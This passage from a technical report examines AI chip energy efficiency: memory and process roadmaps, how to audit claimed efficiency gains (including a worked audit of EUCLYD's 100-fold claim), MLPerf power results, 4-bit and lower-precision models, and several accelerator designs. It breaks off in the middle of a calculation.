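Adding a second memory stack beside the first doubles capacity and bandwidth but leaves the energy per bit unchanged. It can save energy indirectly, because an accelerator with room for more conversations can serve larger batches. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki list 288 gigabytes and 1,400 watts for the B300, and 432 gigabytes and 1,600 watts for AMD's MI400X, which is 50 percent more memory for 14 percent more power.

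New processes help less with memory than with arithmetic. ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS reports TSMC's claim that A14's on-chip memory will be 24 percent more energy-efficient than N2P's, and IT之家 puts its density at 48 megabits per square millimetre. An 800-square-millimetre die filled with this memory would hold 4.8 gigabytes, so large models will still need memory outside the processor. In the A100, Karfakis and colleagues traced 8.5 of the 13.1 pJ per bit of an HBM read to the processor chip. If a newer chip has the same split, moving from N3E to N2P could cut the processor chip's share of the read energy by at most 36 percent, and the total by at most 23 percent. At that limit, HBM reads would become 1.3 times as efficient and arithmetic 1.56 times as efficient.

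### Optical links

Copper wires lose more of a signal the farther it travels and the higher its data rate, so long electrical links need strong transmitters. Light loses very little in a glass fibre, so nearly all the energy an optical link uses goes into converting the signal at each end. Data centres already connect racks with fibre, using optical modules that plug into the edge of a circuit board, but the signal still has to cross the board electrically to reach the module.

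Co-packaged optics puts the electrical-optical converter inside the chip's package. TSMC says this makes the link twice as power-efficient as a pluggable module and cuts its delay tenfold, and that production will begin in 2026. The light carries data but does no arithmetic, so the overall saving depends on how much energy the network uses. If optical links took 10 percent of a cluster's electricity, halving that would save 5 percent, but a model that fits on one chip would gain nothing.

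### Carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional semiconductors

Silicon conducts poorly when the channel is only a few atoms thick, which limits how short the gate can be. Two alternatives still conduct well at that thickness: carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide, and two-dimensional semiconductors such as molybdenum disulfide, which form sheets three atoms thick. A gate controls either one very well, so in principle the transistor can run at a lower voltage.

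Processors made from carbon nanotubes or two-dimensional materials still have few transistors. The largest nanotube processor built up to 2025 is a 16-bit machine with more than 14,000 transistors, which engineers at MIT made in 2019. The largest processor made from two-dimensional materials as of 2025, a 32-bit design from Fudan University in Shanghai, has 5,900. Silicon microprocessors had reached these counts by the second half of the 1970s. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, nearly six million times as many as the MIT processor. Closing that gap would take more than 22 doublings, or about 45 years at the pace of Moore's law.

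New materials need not take that long, since their makers can use silicon's factories and design software. But the main difficulty is uniformity, which existing machines don't solve. Some nanotubes grow as metals, which never switch off, and the MIT team had to design its logic to tolerate them. A circuit with 14,000 transistors can work despite a defect rate that would ruin a chip with 80 billion. Even a silicon process takes five to seven years to reach high volume, so neither material is likely to affect AI chips before the mid-2030s.

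### From process gains to a yearly rate

A chip that uses 36 percent less power at the same speed performs 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56 times as many operations per joule. Multiplying such factors along TSMC's roadmap, with production dates rounded to the nearest half year, gives these yearly rates.

| Step | Stated gain in operations per joule | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 2.2× | 3 | 30% |
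| N3E to N2P | 1.56× | 3 | 16% |
| N3E to A16 | 1.8 to 2.0× | 3.5 | 19 to 21% |
| N3E to A14 | 2.0× | 4.5 | 17% |
| N3P to A12 | 2.3× | 4.5 | 20% |

The last figure is a distant target that may change, but it is consistent with the others. Multiplying the stated gains from N3E to A14 by A16's gain from backside power gives about 2.4 or 2.5, and N3P is already slightly better than N3E.

Real chips have gained less than TSMC's figures imply. TSMC states a 2.2-fold gain from N16 to N7, but Dally's gain for the whole path from 28 nm to 4 nm, which includes that step, is only threefold, or about 10 percent a year. TSMC's figures describe logic circuits at their best, while an AI chip also contains long wires and memory connections that improve more slowly. Buyers also use part of each gain to run chips faster.

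If chips are to improve 40 percent a year and manufacturing provides 20 percent, everything else must provide about 17 percent a year, because the gains multiply (1.40 / 1.20 ≈ 1.17).

| Total growth in operations per joule | Needed from design if processes give 20% | Needed from design if processes give 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 26% a year (Stanford HAI) | 5% | 15% |
| 40% a year (Epoch AI) | 17% | 27% |
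| 55% a year (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 29% | 41% |

A gain of 40 percent a year compounds to 29-fold over a decade. Manufacturing processes would supply a factor of 6 at TSMC's stated rate or 2.6 at Dally's, so design would have to supply the remaining factor of 5 to 11.

The H100 and the B300 give a rough idea of how hard it is to improve efficiency through design alone. Both chips use TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, so the rise of about 8 percent a year in 16-bit operations per joule from the H100 to the B300 came almost entirely from design.

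## How a claimed efficiency gain is checked

Chip design would have to contribute a 5- to 11-fold efficiency gain over a decade to sustain the current trend, and some companies claim 100-fold or more from a single new chip. Such claims often cover only one operation inside the chip, or compare the chip with a GPU that spends most of its time waiting for data. In those cases, the saving for a whole AI service is much smaller. The Dutch start-up EUCLYD repeated a 100-fold claim in December 2026. It has a working chip, but the 100-fold gain is still a projection, and its figures imply that the GPUs used for comparison run at about 0.2 percent of their peak speed.

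### What to check

1. Did anyone measure the gain on a working chip, or does it come from a simulation or a projection? A simulation may leave out leakage and control circuits, and a projection also assumes a future manufacturing process or workload. Vaire's 4,000-fold figure for reversible chips, for example, is a goal and not a measurement.

2. Which chip, software and batch size form the baseline? Software alone can move it a long way. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software improvements raised its benchmark results by up to 1.6 times between April and September 2026. Batch size matters even more. In the earlier H100 example, serving 180 users together cut the energy per user almost 90-fold, so a company that compared its own fully loaded chip with a GPU serving one user could report such a gain without having improved anything.

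3. What task did the chip perform, and how good was the output? A small image-recognition network may fit into a chip's own memory, but a large language model won't. A system that makes more mistakes may also need several attempts to finish a job.

4. At what precision did each chip run? Most of the gain in operations per joule from the H100 to the B300, for example, is available only at 4 bits.

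5. Does the energy figure include memory, data conversion, the host processor and cooling? Analog and optical chips need circuits that convert signals to and from digital form, and most accelerators need an ordinary processor to feed them work. For cooling, data-centre operators use power usage effectiveness, the energy entering the building divided by the energy that reaches the computers. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki call it the standard measure for a facility. If both chips could run in the same building, this factor applies to both and cancels out. It matters when the new chip needs special cooling, such as a refrigerator at 4 kelvin.

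6. Are speed and cost the same? As with reversible logic, a slower chip can save energy and still cost its owner more, because the same work needs more chips. At 2023 prices, even an H100 that used no electricity would have been worth only about 10 percent more to its owner.

### When only part of the energy falls

Suppose a share *f* of a system's energy goes to the part that a new design improves, and the design makes that part *g* times as efficient. The rest of the system still uses 1 − *f* of the original energy, and the improved part uses *f*/*g*. Efficiency therefore improves by

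total gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*g*).

With *f* = 0.6 and *g* = 100, the new system uses 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of the old energy, a gain of about 2.46 times. Raising *g* to a million would hardly help, because the 40 percent of the original energy use that the improvement doesn't affect limits the gain to 2.5 times. Computer engineers call the same formula Amdahl's law when they apply it to running time.

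| Share of energy affected | Total gain if *g* = 10 | Total gain if *g* = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (arithmetic, one matrix and one user) | 1.005 | 1.006 | 1.006 |
| 50% (arithmetic, same matrix and 180 users) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A whole system can become 100 times more energy-efficient only if improvements apply to more than 99 percent of its energy use. No new multiplier can achieve that alone, because memory and wiring use too much of the energy.

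If the new design needs extra equipment, the denominator also includes the energy that equipment uses. Converters that use a tenth of the old system's energy would reduce the gain in the first example from 2.5 to 1 / (0.406 + 0.1) ≈ 2.0. The share *f* depends on the workload, so the same chip can have very different system-level gains for different customers.

### Why peak operations per watt mislead

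Manufacturers calculate peak operations per watt by assuming that every arithmetic circuit is busy in every clock cycle. A company can raise this figure by adding multipliers, even if the memory is too slow to supply them with numbers. The chip would then look more efficient, but a language model running on it would produce no more text for a single user.

Peak figures can also understate real progress. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, estimates how much work a chip can do for AI agents, which are programs in which a model works through many steps and uses software tools. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity on such work, but only 2.5 times its peak 8-bit speed. If the GB300's GPU draws twice the H100's power, its capacity per joule is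 roughly 12 times the H100's, while its peak speed gives a gain of only 1.25 times. The wiring between chips explains part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs each have 1.9 times the capacity when 72 of them, rather than eight, share a fast network.

Tokens per joule measures the output that customers pay for, but a system can score higher simply by processing larger batches and answering each user more slowly. In one set of results, Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, produced 804 tokens per second with five simultaneous requests, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. If the system drew the same power both times, it used 61 times as much energy per token with five requests as with 1,536.

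A fairer test sets a minimum speed per user and compares the most tokens per joule each system can produce at or above that speed. MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark released in November 2026, provides the data for this comparison. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives Nvidia's results for Kimi K3, a large open model, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user.

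| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| First token arrives within (90% of requests) | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.9 kilowatts | 60 kilowatts |
| Tokens per joule | 0.41 | 0.037 |

The last row, tokens per second divided by watts, shows an 11-fold advantage for Vera Rubin. Most of that comes from batching. At this response speed, Vera Rubin could serve 32 requests per GPU, while the GB300 could serve only one. A lower speed requirement would probably narrow the gap by letting the GB300 use larger batches. The gap is much smaller in tests that leave more room for batching. HardverFokusz.hu puts Vera Rubin 95 percent ahead of the GB300 in an inference test, and Koparkar reports up to twice the performance per GPU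 in training. A buyer who needs fast answers may get close to the 11-fold gain, but one who processes documents overnight would probably get much less.

Even this comparison doesn't hold everything constant, since Vera Rubin took twice as long to produce a first token. The power figures are also uncertain, because NVIDIA (2026) describes them as provisioned power, the amount set aside for a system, which may differ from what it draws. They may also cover different equipment, since the GB300's figure works out at 1,250 watts per GPU, less than the 1,400-watt limit of the chip alone, while Vera Rubin's is about 3,150 watts. If the GB300's figure is too low, Vera Rubin's true advantage is larger than a factor of 11. As of mid-November, MLCommons, the industry group that runs MLPerf, had not yet verified the Vera Rubin result.

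Some researchers include output quality in the measure. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025) divides a system's average accuracy on a set of tasks by its average power draw. The score can compare different models on different machines, but it ignores how long each answer takes, because a watt measures energy per second. A computer that draws half the power and takes ten times as long gets twice the score for the same accuracy, although it uses five times as much energy per answer. Measuring accuracy per joule would avoid this problem.

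### MLPerf and its power measurements

MLPerf is the best-known independent test of AI hardware. In its "closed" division, every company runs the same models under the same rules, so a company can't improve its score by using a worse model. Dell Technologies' *Measuring system performance* lists the main rules: others must be able to reproduce a result, the output must reach a target accuracy, and each entry must pass compliance tests.

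Energy measurement has always been optional in MLPerf. MLCommons (2021) introduced it with the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, another benchmark organisation, and published 864 power results in the first round. The August 2024 round had only 31, from three systems, according to insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024). The rules are thorough. *MLPerf Power* (2024) covers systems from microwatt sensors to megawatt data centres. MLCommons sets eleven requirements, including that testers count equipment shared between machines in the measurement and, where feasible, connect a physical power analyser. But few companies go through this process, so most MLPerf results measure operations per second, not operations per joule.

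The latest inference round, v6.1, came out in September 2026. AMD led the DeepSeek-R1 test with a cluster of 512 MI355X chips, while Nvidia's largest entries had 288. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's GB300 led the GPT-OSS 120B test among systems of 8 and 72 GPUs. A cluster's total speed depends on how many chips its owner connects, so these rankings don't show which chip is more efficient. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) similarly noted that in the April round the three main chipmakers entered different configurations, models and scenarios, and each emphasised the results that suited it.

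Novel chips are almost absent from MLPerf. All the accelerators in the April round came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, and HardverFokusz.hu lists the same three companies for September. Analog, optical and probabilistic chips were missing from the April results, but so was Google's current TPU, a commercial success, so absence doesn't prove that a chip performs badly. Small companies can take part, as the start-up Untether AI did in 2024, when it submitted both speed and power results.

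MLPerf Endpoints should be easier to take part in than the older tests, which had to run inside the system under test. It sends requests over a network and, according to MLCommons (2026), needs only a web address. It plots total output against speed per user, which makes it harder to advertise only the most favourable point. According to NVIDIA, MLCommons checks quality by comparing the model's use of software tools with reference answers, and separately tests whether the model can still fix real software bugs. The new method's weakness is that nobody can measure a machine's electricity use through a web address.

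### Tests by outside analysts

Analysts now publish their own inference tests, including AgentX from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and AgentPerf from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Koparkar, writing for Nvidia, reports that Vera Rubin leads both. Epoch AI's index instead estimates performance from a model of the workload, which lets it cover many chips but is less direct than testing each one. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity behind it grew only 2.6-fold.

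The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius proposed stricter rules in November 2026. Testers would use the same workload and response targets for every system, measure the whole system including its software, run it for at least eight hours and count only successful output. A related measure, goodput, is the number of requests per second that meet every response target. As an operator admits more requests, total output can keep rising while goodput falls, because more users wait too long.

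WEKA and Nebius tried their rules on eight B300 GPUs serving 512 coding sessions at once. Adding shared flash storage that kept the context of earlier requests let the GPUs produce 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. Without it, 60 percent of the GPUs' prefill work was recalculating text they had already processed. WEKA sells such storage, so the workload may favour it. But a new chip tested with this storage against GPUs without it would have a 3.7-fold advantage unrelated to its circuits.

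### An audit of EUCLYD's 100-fold claim

EUCLYD, based in Eindhoven, is developing a digital inference chip called CRAFTWERK. Each package is designed to hold 16,384 small processors and one terabyte of memory, with 32 packages in a rack. Before any chip existed, IO+'s *Euclyd promises an exascale token factory with minimal power draw* (2025) reported the company's main claim that a rack would draw 125 kilowatts, produce 7.68 million tokens per second and be 100 times better than leading alternatives in power efficiency and cost per token. The figures came from a model of the rack running Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

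EUCLYD had a working chip by December 2026. Ten weeks after the first samples arrived from Samsung's factory, a system of several chips ran a complete language model in the laboratory, according to Engineers Online's *Euclyd krijgt eerste programmeerbare AI-processor binnen tien weken aan de praat* (2026). IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) adds that the 8 nm chip uses 4.1 pJ for one multiplication and addition. The article first says the chip demonstrated a 100-fold improvement, but later attributes that figure and the token rate to EUCLYD's own estimates, which are the same as in 2025.

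| Check | Published information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain measured on silicon | The 100-fold figure is a projection for a future rack | Failed |
| Baseline chip | "Leading competitors", without names | Undisclosed |
| Baseline software and batch size | None | Undisclosed |
| Task | Llama 4 Maverick | Met |
| Output quality | No accuracy figures | Undisclosed |
| Precision | Peak speeds at 4 and 16 bits, but no precision for the token rate | Undisclosed |
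| Memory and data conversion | The rack's power covers memory, and a digital chip needs no converters | Met |
| Host processor and cooling | No breakdown of the 125 kilowatts | Undisclosed |
| Response speed | No speed per user | Undisclosed |
| Cost | No price for the rack | Undisclosed |

Some of the missing information follows from the numbers. The projected rack would produce 7.68 million / 125,000 ≈ 61 tokens per joule, so it could spend about 16 millijoules on each token. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its weights for a token, and each weight needs one multiplication and addition. At the measured 4.1 pJ, the arithmetic alone would take

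17 × 10⁹ × 4.1 pJ ≈ 70 millijoules,

more than four times what the projection allows for the entire rack. EUCLYD expects less than 1 pJ from a 2 nm version. That would be a fourfold improvement, more than Nvidia's chips gained from 12 years of smaller transistors. Even at 1 pJ, the arithmetic would use the whole 16 millijoules and leave nothing for memory.

At 7.68 million tokens per second, the rack would perform about 261 quadrillion FLOPs per second, slightly more than its 16-bit peak of 256 quadrillion, so the projection must rely on lower precision. At 4 bits the rack's peak is four times as high, and it would need a utilisation of about 25 percent, which is plausible. That 4-bit peak works out to 8.2 trillion FLOPs per joule. Nvidia's B300 chip already reaches 10 trillion, not counting the power used by the rest of its rack, so almost none of the 100-fold gain can come from more efficient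 arithmetic.

The claimed gain would have to come from keeping the arithmetic circuits busier than a GPU does. If 61 tokens per joule is a 100-fold improvement, the baseline produces 0.61 tokens per joule. A 1,400-watt B300 at that efficiency would produce 860 tokens per second, or 0.2 percent of its peak 4-bit speed. GPUs run that slowly when they serve one user at a time, and sometimes when they have to answer very quickly. But EUCLYD's token rate is for a rack serving many users, so the comparison would be fair only if the rack answered each user as fast as the baseline GPU does.

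Memory would limit how many users the rack could serve. Its projected output of 7.68 million tokens per second is enough for about 150,000 users at 50 tokens per second each, but its 32 terabytes of memory would give each of them at most 210 megabytes. Llama 4 Maverick stores roughly 100 kilobytes of context per token at 8 bits, so each user would have room for about 2,000 tokens. According to NVIDIA, the median context in the coding and office tasks of MLPerf Endpoints is already about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response. EUCLYD designed the rack for AI agents, but with contexts of that size, the rack could reach its projected output only if each agent ran many times faster than 50 tokens per second.

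Such speeds would depend on the memory, which *Euclyd raises $230M+ to develop chips for AI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) describes only in the company's general terms. The 2025 announcement gave each package a bandwidth of 8,000 terabytes per second. Each package's share of the rack's 125 kilowatts is 3,900 watts, so at full bandwidth the memory could use no more than 0.06 pJ per bit, even if nothing else used any power. Either EUCLYD has memory at least 50 times as efficient as recent types of HBM, or the rack cannot use its full bandwidth within 125 kilowatts.

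The baseline has also changed, while the claimed gain has stayed the same. In 2025 EUCLYD compared its design with the alternatives of the time, and IO+ has since reported a gain of up to 100 times over Vera Rubin. By Nvidia's figures, Vera Rubin produces 5 to 10 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 at matched response speeds. A design 100 times as efficient as the GB300 would therefore be only 10 to 20 times as efficient as Vera Rubin.

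EUCLYD could still achieve a large gain, because its short data paths address the part of inference that uses the most energy. Even a tenfold improvement over current GPUs would be remarkable. The company plans early deliveries in 2027 and 2028 and full production of the multi-chip system in 2028. It could publish a speed and power result much sooner, because a system that already runs a language model in the laboratory needs little more than a network connection to take part in MLPerf Endpoints.

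## Digital chips built for AI

Engineers can make ordinary digital transistors more efficient for AI by using shorter numbers, moving data less and leaving out circuits that AI doesn't need. Shorter numbers have saved the most so far. Language models now train and run mostly on 4-bit numbers with little loss of quality, but at 2 bits they often become much worse. Start-ups claim further gains of 10-fold or more by arranging the same transistors differently. The 17-fold gain in tokens per watt that the start-up Tensordyne announced in June 2026 has only been simulated, and the company's new arithmetic could account for only a small part of it.

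### What fewer bits save

A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers takes 16 × 16 = 256 one-bit products, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64. The table applies this square rule to the 45 nm figures given earlier, 0.62 pJ for a 16-bit multiplication and 640 pJ for reading a 16-bit number from off-chip memory.

| Bits | One-bit products | Multiplication | Off-chip read |
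|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 0.62 pJ | 640 pJ |
| 8 | 64 | 0.16 pJ | 320 pJ |
| 4 | 16 | 0.04 pJ | 160 pJ |

Shortening numbers from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy needed to multiply them 16-fold, but the energy needed to read them from memory only fourfold. A chip that answers one user at a time uses nearly all its energy to read weights, so it becomes about four times as efficient.

To multiply floating-point numbers, a chip multiplies only their fractions and adds their exponents. The work therefore depends on the square of the fraction's length, as Tensordyne explains in describing its own chip. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for AI, has 7 fraction bits and an implied leading 1, so it needs 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products. The common 8-bit format needs 4 × 4 = 16 and the 4-bit format 2 × 2 = 4, so each halving of the format's length still cuts the number of products to a quarter. Whole chips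 gain less, partly because they add up the products at 32 bits whatever the precision of the inputs. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, the GB300 multiplies matrices twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16.

### Training with 4-bit numbers

Apart from its sign, a 4-bit floating-point number can take only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's NVFP4 format can represent more values because every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the storage to 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a block is 0.3, the chip sets the scale to 0.05 and stores 0.3 as 6. A weight of 0.12 becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2, or 0.10 after multiplying by the scale. If the block also contained a 3.0, the scale would have to be 0.5, and the 0.12 would become 0.24 and round to zero.

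To limit this damage, training software mixes the numbers in a block before rounding, which spreads any one large value over many. It mixes the numbers they are multiplied by in a matching way, so the mixing does not change the result. It also rounds some numbers at random. For example, 2.4 becomes 3 in 40 percent of cases and 2 in the rest, so the average stays 2.4.

In the 2025 report, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained at 8 bits. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the 8-bit model scored 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model's average coding score was lower, at 56.7 percent compared with 59.5 percent, though Nvidia suspects noise in the tests. Its final loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, was slightly more than 1.5 percent higher than the 8-bit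 model's.

Nvidia has since used the method to train a much larger model, with 550 billion weights, on 20 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how the team estimated how much low precision raised the model's loss. At three points in training, they switched a copy of the model to 16 bits and trained it on 74 billion more tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4 percent higher than that of the 16-bit copies. This is weaker evidence than a second full run at 16 bits, because each copy had already been trained on trillions of tokens at 4 bits.

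Both models kept about the last 15 percent of their layers, and some other sensitive parts, at higher precision than 4 bits. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested whether this is necessary. When they put every layer of an 8-billion-weight model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. With the last 15 percent of layers at 16 bits, the model completed a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2 percent above that of a 16-bit run. They also found that weaker methods often looked best early on and that the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens, so a short test can pick the wrong method.

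The whole training run speeds up much less than the multiplications do. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a model with about 4 billion weights, reports a gain of roughly 20 percent over 16-bit training. By the formula from the previous section, that is what a chip would gain if 4-bit circuits made 22 percent of the work four times as fast:

1 / (0.78 + 0.22 / 4) ≈ 1.2.

The rest of the time goes to steps that stay at higher precision, to moving data and to converting numbers. Larger models spend more of their time multiplying big matrices, so they probably gain more.

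### Running models at 4 bits and below

For inference, engineers can round a finished model's weights and test the result. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the same model on 13 benchmarks. The 4-bit version's average score is only about 0.15 percentage points lower. Both versions fix 52.2 percent of the bugs in one software test, but the 4-bit version scores 2.4 points lower on a test of command-line work. Its answers are about the same length as the 16-bit version's, so longer output doesn't offset the saving from using fewer bits.

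A model's quality falls sharply somewhere between 4 and 2 bits per weight. *Any-Rate* (2026) compresses Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, to several sizes. The model solves 6 percent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark at 2 bits per weight and 37 percent at 2.5 bits.

Models that reason at length also often fail to stop when their weights are reduced to 2 bits. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, found that such models repeat themselves, sometimes after reaching the right answer. The 2-bit version of the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B solved 17.2 percent of a set of competition problems. Software that detected the loops and either accepted an earlier answer or passed the problem to the 16-bit model raised this to 74.2 percent. Longer answers also use more energy. A 2-bit weight takes half the memory traffic of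 a 4-bit one, so an answer twice as long cancels the saving. Benchmarks that cut answers off at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens don't show this extra energy use.

Retraining a model at low precision can preserve most of its accuracy, though not for every model. In *Bit-by-Bit* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B's GSM8K score fell only from 84 to 81 percent when both the weights and the numbers they multiply had 2 bits. The older Llama2-13B's score fell from 22 to 11 percent.

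*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) offers a way to judge whether fewer bits are worthwhile. It treats a model with *N* weights of *b* bits as if it had only *N* × *f*(*b*) full-precision weights, where *f* rises towards 1 as bits are added. A memory of *M* bits holds *M*/*b* weights, so the effective size of the largest model that fits is

*M* × *f*(*b*) / *b*.

Cutting weights from 4 bits to 2 helps only if each weight keeps more than half of its effectiveness. Otherwise, a 4-bit model with half as many weights would do better in the same memory.

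### Skipping zeros

Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip can save energy by skipping those multiplications. Amin and Shah (2025) report that this cut the power used by the arithmetic units by 45 percent in Eyeriss, a 65 nm research chip for image recognition. Image networks of that time turned every negative intermediate result into zero, which produced many zeros to skip.

Sparsity saves proportionally less memory as precision falls, because the chip must also store the positions of the remaining weights, which take the same space at any precision. Nvidia's version keeps two weights in every group of four. There are six possible pairs, so recording which pair remains takes at least log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. With 16-bit weights, the group shrinks from 64 bits to 34.6, a saving of 46 percent. With 4-bit weights, it shrinks from 16 bits to 10.6, a saving of 34 percent.

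Skipping whole blocks of weights avoids most of this bookkeeping. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights per token, which cuts the arithmetic tenfold on any chip, but the memory still has to hold all 550 billion. When a chip serves many users at once, it also has to read most of the experts, because different users' tokens need different ones.

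### Designs that cut data movement

The designs in the table differ mainly in which part of the energy use they reduce. Where a company gives no direct energy comparison, the table shows a limit calculated from the energy figures in earlier sections.

| Design | Saves | Gives up | Gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier grids (Google's TPUs, Eyeriss) | On-chip memory reads | Efficiency with small batches | 10× over a mobile GPU for Eyeriss | Measured on a test chip |
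| Large on-chip memory (Groq, Cerebras) | Off-chip memory reads | Capacity | 3 to 8× for each weight read | Calculated; chips on sale |
| Fixed model (Taalas) | All weight reads | Ability to change the model | Up to 180× for one user, 2× for 180 users | Calculated limit |
| Logarithmic arithmetic (Tensordyne) | Multiplier area and power | Some accuracy | 17× in tokens per watt | Simulation |
| Low voltage (Etched) | Switching energy | Circuit speed | About 4× for arithmetic | Working chip, no published figures at launch |

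**Multiplier grids.** Google's TPUs multiply matrices in a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers along in a fixed rhythm:

1. The chip loads one weight into each cell and leaves it there.
2. In every clock cycle, each input number moves one cell to the right, and the cell multiplies it by its weight.
3. The cell adds the product to a running sum from the cell above and passes the new sum down.
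4. Finished sums leave the grid at the bottom.

In a grid, each number travels only to a neighbouring cell, and one memory read serves a whole row. A read from the A100's larger on-chip memory takes 75 pJ, which would come to 0.6 pJ per multiplication if shared across a row of 128 cells. The grid loses its advantage when few inputs share the same weights, because the chip then spends most of its time loading new ones. Nvidia's Tensor Cores also reuse numbers across small matrices, so a start-up's grid chip gains much less over a current GPU than Eyeriss gained over a mobile one.

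**Large on-chip memory** avoids reading weights from off-chip memory (HBM). Groq's chips keep the weights in SRAM next to the arithmetic circuits. Cerebras makes an entire wafer into one chip, so data can move between regions without leaving the silicon. In the A100, reading a 16-bit number takes 25 to 75 pJ on-chip and 210 pJ off-chip, so an off-chip read uses about 3 to 8 times as much energy.

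These chips run out of memory quickly. Tensordyne, which competes with both companies, estimates that Llama 3.3-70B needs four racks of Cerebras machines or nine of Groq's. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 10 trillion weights would take 5 terabytes, or 10,000 chips with half a gigabyte each. Customers accept this for speed. Nvidia now combines Groq's chips with its own Rubin GPUs. According to Tensordyne, Nvidia has projected prices of up to $150 per million tokens for a very large model that answers at 800 tokens per second. Operations per second for one user can therefore rise while operations per dollar fall. Amazon has also entered this market with a chip called Trainium3SR, which SemiAnalysis covered in December 2026.

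**Fixed-model chips** go furthest in removing data movement. Taalas builds the weights of a single model into the circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them. Fixed weights can also simplify the arithmetic. To multiply a binary number by 6, for example, the circuit can add a copy shifted left by one place to a copy shifted left by two, which takes one adder and no multiplier.

In the earlier example of one matrix and one user, reading weights took 3,135 of about 3,150 microjoules, so eliminating those reads could cut energy by at most about 180-fold. If 180 users share each read, eliminating it could at most halve the energy. Actual savings would be smaller, because a language model must still store and read each user's context. Tensordyne acknowledges that Taalas's approach is fast and cheap but points out that every new model needs a new chip, which takes months or years, and that the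 circuit limits the model's size. A fixed chip therefore suits a small model that its owner expects to run unchanged for a long time.

### Logarithmic arithmetic: Tensordyne

Tensordyne's processor, Napier, turns multiplication into addition by using logarithms. For example, the base-2 logarithms of 8 and 16 are 3 and 4. Their sum is 7, and 2⁷ = 128, which is 8 × 16. An adder needs far fewer transistors than a multiplier. But a neural network also has to add up the products, which is hard to do with logarithms, so the chip converts each product back into an ordinary number first. Tensordyne says that larger companies gave up on the idea because these conversions used more energy than the adders saved.

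Tensordyne's solution starts from the Mitchell approximation, which treats log₂(1 + *x*) as roughly *x* for *x* between 0 and 1. This lets the chip read the fraction bits as the logarithm. To multiply 1.5 by 1.5, it adds 0.5 and 0.5 to get 1, which gives 2¹ = 2. That is 11 percent below the correct answer, 2.25. Tensordyne says that it adds a correction that reduces the error to less than 0.08 percent, and that the resulting circuits take a third of the area and a fifth of the power.

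An earlier 7 nm chip gives the idea some support. The company says outside case studies found it 7 to 30 times as efficient as chips from Nvidia and Qualcomm. But that chip ran small models, which the company had to retrain to tolerate the uncorrected shortcut.

Tensordyne (2026) said in its June announcement that a Napier rack delivers 17 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems and 13 times as many tokens per second. The announcement doesn't specify which Blackwell system, AI model or batch size the comparison used. According to a note in the company's longer description, which cites data from August, the figures come from modelling and simulation, and the company will verify them once the factory delivers the chips. TweakTown's *US AI startup Tensordyne claims 3nm Napier chip outperforms NVIDIA Blackwell* reports plans for beta systems in the first quarter of 2027 and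 wider shipments by the end of June.

The company's own figures suggest that logarithmic arithmetic supplies little of the 17-fold gain. Tensordyne puts computing at about 60 percent of inference energy, based on Google's figure for its TPUs. If all of that were arithmetic and fell to a fifth, the system would become

1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 5) ≈ 1.9 times

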